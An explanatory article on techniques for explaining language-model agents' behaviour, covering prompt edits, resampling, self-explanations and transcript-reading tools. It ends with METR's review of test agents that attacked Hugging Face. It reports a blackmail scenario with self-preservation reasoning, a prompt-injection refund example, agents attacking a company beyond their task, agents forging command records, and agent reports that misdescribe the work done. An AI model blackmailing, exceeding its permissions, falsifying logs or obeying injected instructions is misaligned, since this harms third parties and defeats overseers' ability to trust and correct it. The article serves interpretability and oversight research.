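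Participants would therefore have to choose their own states and questions, without knowing whether the robot had a fault. Every group would need the same amount of time, and one group would have to watch the robot without any explanation. The researchers would also need more than one measure, or the choice of task could determine which technique scored best.

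## The three techniques applied to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web or editing a file, and adds the results to the text. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary writing, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. The policy is the language model, the state is all the text so far, and an action is the model's next message or command. Researchers usually call a recorded trajectory a transcript.

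Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot. It receives the manager's instructions, a log of the shift and the latest sensor readings, writes some reasoning, and then calls one of three tools: go, wait or charge. The log grows with every step, so the robot never returns to exactly the same state, and no one could write out its policy as a table. There is no fixed list of predicates, and any sentence in the text might affect the action. The model also picks its words partly at random, so from the same state it may go in one run and wait in the next. It usually has no Q-value for each action, which rules out importance scores like the one in HIGHLIGHTS.

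But text is easy to change. Anyone can delete a sentence from a prompt, whereas generating a counterfactual frame of an Atari game took several neural networks.

### Editing the prompt and counting actions

One run before an edit and one after it prove little when the agent acts partly at random. Researchers therefore sample many runs of each version and compare how often the action occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the process in a system called CHIVE:

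1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new answers and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

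In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short function that picks a random number. Of its 30 answers, 26 gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names probably caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured frequencies but not the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as effective if it changes the frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes it by at most 15, and exclude edits in between. The wide gap is sensible because, if a behaviour occurs about half the time, two sets of 30 answers will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time even when the edit has no effect.

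Most of CHIVE's prompts came from ordinary chats. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson instead studied an agent carrying out a task. The model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that the main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. Sometimes the agent added these concerns to the email.

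| Change to the files or prompt | Runs in which the agent disclosed the concerns |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |
| Surveillance content replaced with something mundane | 0% |

No other single edit had more than about a third of the effect of removing the ethical content. The effects were not additive, however. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only after other factors had been removed.

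Testing one factor at a time can overstate or understate a factor's importance. The original warehouse robot drives at a person only when the battery is low and it has a parcel, so removing any one of the three conditions changes its action, and each looks fully responsible. The email agent had several partial reasons to disclose, so removing one left the others in place, and each looked less important than it might have been alone.

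It can also be hard to tell what an edit changed. The agent disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, compared with 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters. That fits the results, but the recipients also differ in whether they have a right to see internal legal documents, as a board does and a landlord doesn't. *Model Incrimination*, which applies the same approach to six environments, relies on agreement between independent experiments because no one knows the true reason for an agent's action.

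These environments were also built to provoke the behaviour, so the 65% figure does not estimate how often such an agent would disclose anything in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions this as a common criticism of research that looks for worrying behaviour.

### Resampling from a chosen step

Researchers can test whether a moment in a run mattered by cutting the transcript there and letting the model continue many times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with the reasoning that models write before they act. In their test scenario, a model can blackmail an employee over an affair, and it often mentions its own survival in its reasoning. They wanted to know whether self-preservation was why it chose blackmail.

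They collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. For each sentence, they removed it and everything after it, then sampled 100 continuations. They kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and compared their outcomes, which ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance. This filter matters because some sentences are so strongly determined by the preceding text that the model writes them again, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains.

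Even then, the model may return to the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and measured the effect in those runs. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would mean a shift from 50% to about 54%. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

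Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. Writing those sentences made little difference in the experiment, but a motive could still affect the model without appearing in its reasoning. Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, because the hint had influenced many small steps, none of which looked decisive.

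Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, resamples whole steps of an agent's run. His example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the decision often prevents the refund, but so does resampling the harmless lookup before it, because the agent then makes the decision again. Early steps therefore look like causes even when they aren't. To correct for this, Shah blames the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference, because the outcome is settled after that.

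The rule found the right step in small artificial examples with a known answer. An effect counts as "clear" if its confidence interval excludes zero, so the result depends on the number of runs. With too few runs, a weak effect at a late step would go undetected, and the rule would identify an earlier step as the one at fault.

A changed run can also succeed by luck, as when Dong and colleagues improved on a recorded run just by rerunning the same policy. *ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against this by restoring the environment to the chosen step and checking that every earlier observation matches the recording exactly. It then compares continuations after the new action with continuations after the original one, which serves as a placebo, and counts only the difference as the effect of the change.

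Comparing an original run with an altered one works for final outcomes but not for later steps, because the runs soon have little in common. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action and found that the agent picked the same next action as in the original run only 28% of the time. By then, the pages it had reached in the two runs scored 0.52 out of 1 for shared words.

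*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping the response fixed. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities at each point in that response under two different prompts. This can reveal an influence that a single sampled response would hide, but it doesn't show what the agent would have gone on to do.

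### Asking the agent about itself

None of the classical agents could answer questions about its own behaviour, so a separate program had to answer them. Users can ask a language model directly, and it often explains its actions without being asked. But it generates these explanations in the same way as any other text, and they may not match what caused the actions.

Im and colleagues measured one kind of mismatch between what influences a model's answers and what its responses acknowledge. They gave two models stories about ethical dilemmas and added a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. The researchers found an explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek, though their search relied partly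 on keywords and may have missed some. The suggestion probably made no difference to many of the responses that didn't mention it, so not all of them were misleading.

The email agent, by contrast, tended to give many reasons at once, including legal, ethical and financial ones. The ethical content had the largest measured effect, but ethics was not the reason the agent mentioned most.

Models are not much better at describing their general habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models how they typically behave on 23 points, such as when they ask the user questions. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on roughly half of the points.

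Some evidence also favours self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict a model's behaviour better when given its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, reaching about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. To find out whether the models were using private knowledge of themselves, the researchers trained two small models, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so at least in this test, the models had no special access to their own reasons.

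In everyday use, people mostly see these accounts in the reports coding agents write when they finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log when scored only on the types of action.

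A report can reasonably leave some actions out, since sessions with any logged actions had about 65 of them on average. More worryingly, the reports were equally incomplete whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a reader can't use the amount of detail as a warning sign. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Rare actions are easy to miss here too. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder.

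### Asking another model to read the transcripts

The alternative is to query the transcripts instead of the agent. A database search works for anything the transcripts record in a fixed form, such as which tool the agent called. Questions like "Did the agent cheat?" require reading the text, and *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, from the research lab Transluce, notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Transluce therefore built Docent, a tool that uses language models to read the transcripts.

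Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a procedure in which a model first applies a rubric to each transcript separately. For the warehouse robot, the rubric might be "Does the robot drive on while the readings show a person in the aisle? If so, describe what happened just before." A second step groups the answers, so the manager might see one cluster of cases with a low battery and a parcel. Unlike ASQ-IT's menus, the rubric can mention anything that appears in the text. But a word like "cheating" is too vague for a model to apply consistently, so Docent also has tools for turning it into a detailed set of rules.

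The reliability of the answers depends on the model that reads the log, and its accuracy varies widely between tasks. Shah reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, the best model judges identified the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check whether the log supported claims from agents' reports. Of 99 claims that a person also checked, the person accepted 36 and the model accepted 66. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about how often the reports were false.

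The reading model's errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the robot drives at a person in 5 of 1,000 transcripts, and the reading model finds all five but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The manager gets a list of about 55 transcripts, 50 of them false alarms. Checking 55 transcripts is much easier than reading 1,000, so the search is still worthwhile. But a manager who used the length of the list to estimate how often the robot drives at people would get a figure eleven times too high.

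A model that reads a transcript may also miss the cause of a behaviour, because the transcript may not contain it. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to read a transcript and predict which edits would change the target model's behaviour. None of the three tools they gave it for inspecting the target model's internal activity improved its predictions. In Anthropic's blog post about the work, they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until someone has tested them with an experiment.

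### Digests of thousands of transcripts

A digest adds a stage to this process. A model or a program condenses the readings into an account of how the agent behaves overall. SySLLM did something similar for agents in small grid games. When there are thousands of long transcripts, few readers will check the account against them.

Fixing the questions in advance can limit the errors. Song and colleagues ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, producing 4,644 transcripts. A judge model then labelled every transcript on the same 23 points, without knowing which agent had produced it. An agent's profile is the share of its transcripts that received each label. For example, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when a request left something out, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in the gap without mentioning it.

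To choose a judge, Song and colleagues had three people label 17 transcripts on all 23 points. The best of four candidate models agreed with the majority label in 83.5% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the model using the same cases. Random errors of this size would make a profile less precise without changing its overall pattern, and the profiles did stay recognisable when the researchers built them from different tasks. A rare fault would still be easy to miss, since each model's profile is based on only 258 transcripts.

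Docent can instead write a free-form report with citations. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes the sequence of reading steps behind a report as the report's audit trail. Each step can cite only what it received directly. If the final step received cluster descriptions, its citations lead to those, and the reader has to go back through the earlier steps to reach an actual run.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

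In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining what the agents had done. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

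The team's main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files, recovered from a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, so the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, sort the messages into categories and pick out passages for them to read. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

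From these records, METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some findings came from small samples. For example, in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent, a result compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48% of all runs. The team merged two categories in its chart when the program that sorted messages was especially bad at telling them apart.

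The team first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the team couldn't learn what agents on the board did when they weren't attacking anything. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected because the agents had used the board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report.

To estimate what was still missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

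In over 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also deliberately falsified commands so that the record differed from what they ran, a problem that recordings of the warehouse robot wouldn't have. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but the team couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

METR is more worried about its own analysis. One of the analysis agents missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The team checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. They expect it to contain other errors, and they couldn't rule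 out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself run some of the agents in the incident, misled them on purpose.

The report reflects these doubts by saying only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the agents' wish to understand how the test was scored. That conclusion rests on the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other, the kind of evidence that proved unreliable for the email agent and in the blackmail scenario. The obvious check would be to return to the moment when an agent decided to join the attack, change what it knew about the scoring, and count how often it still joined. METR couldn't do this for about 95% of the agents, because they ran on an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.
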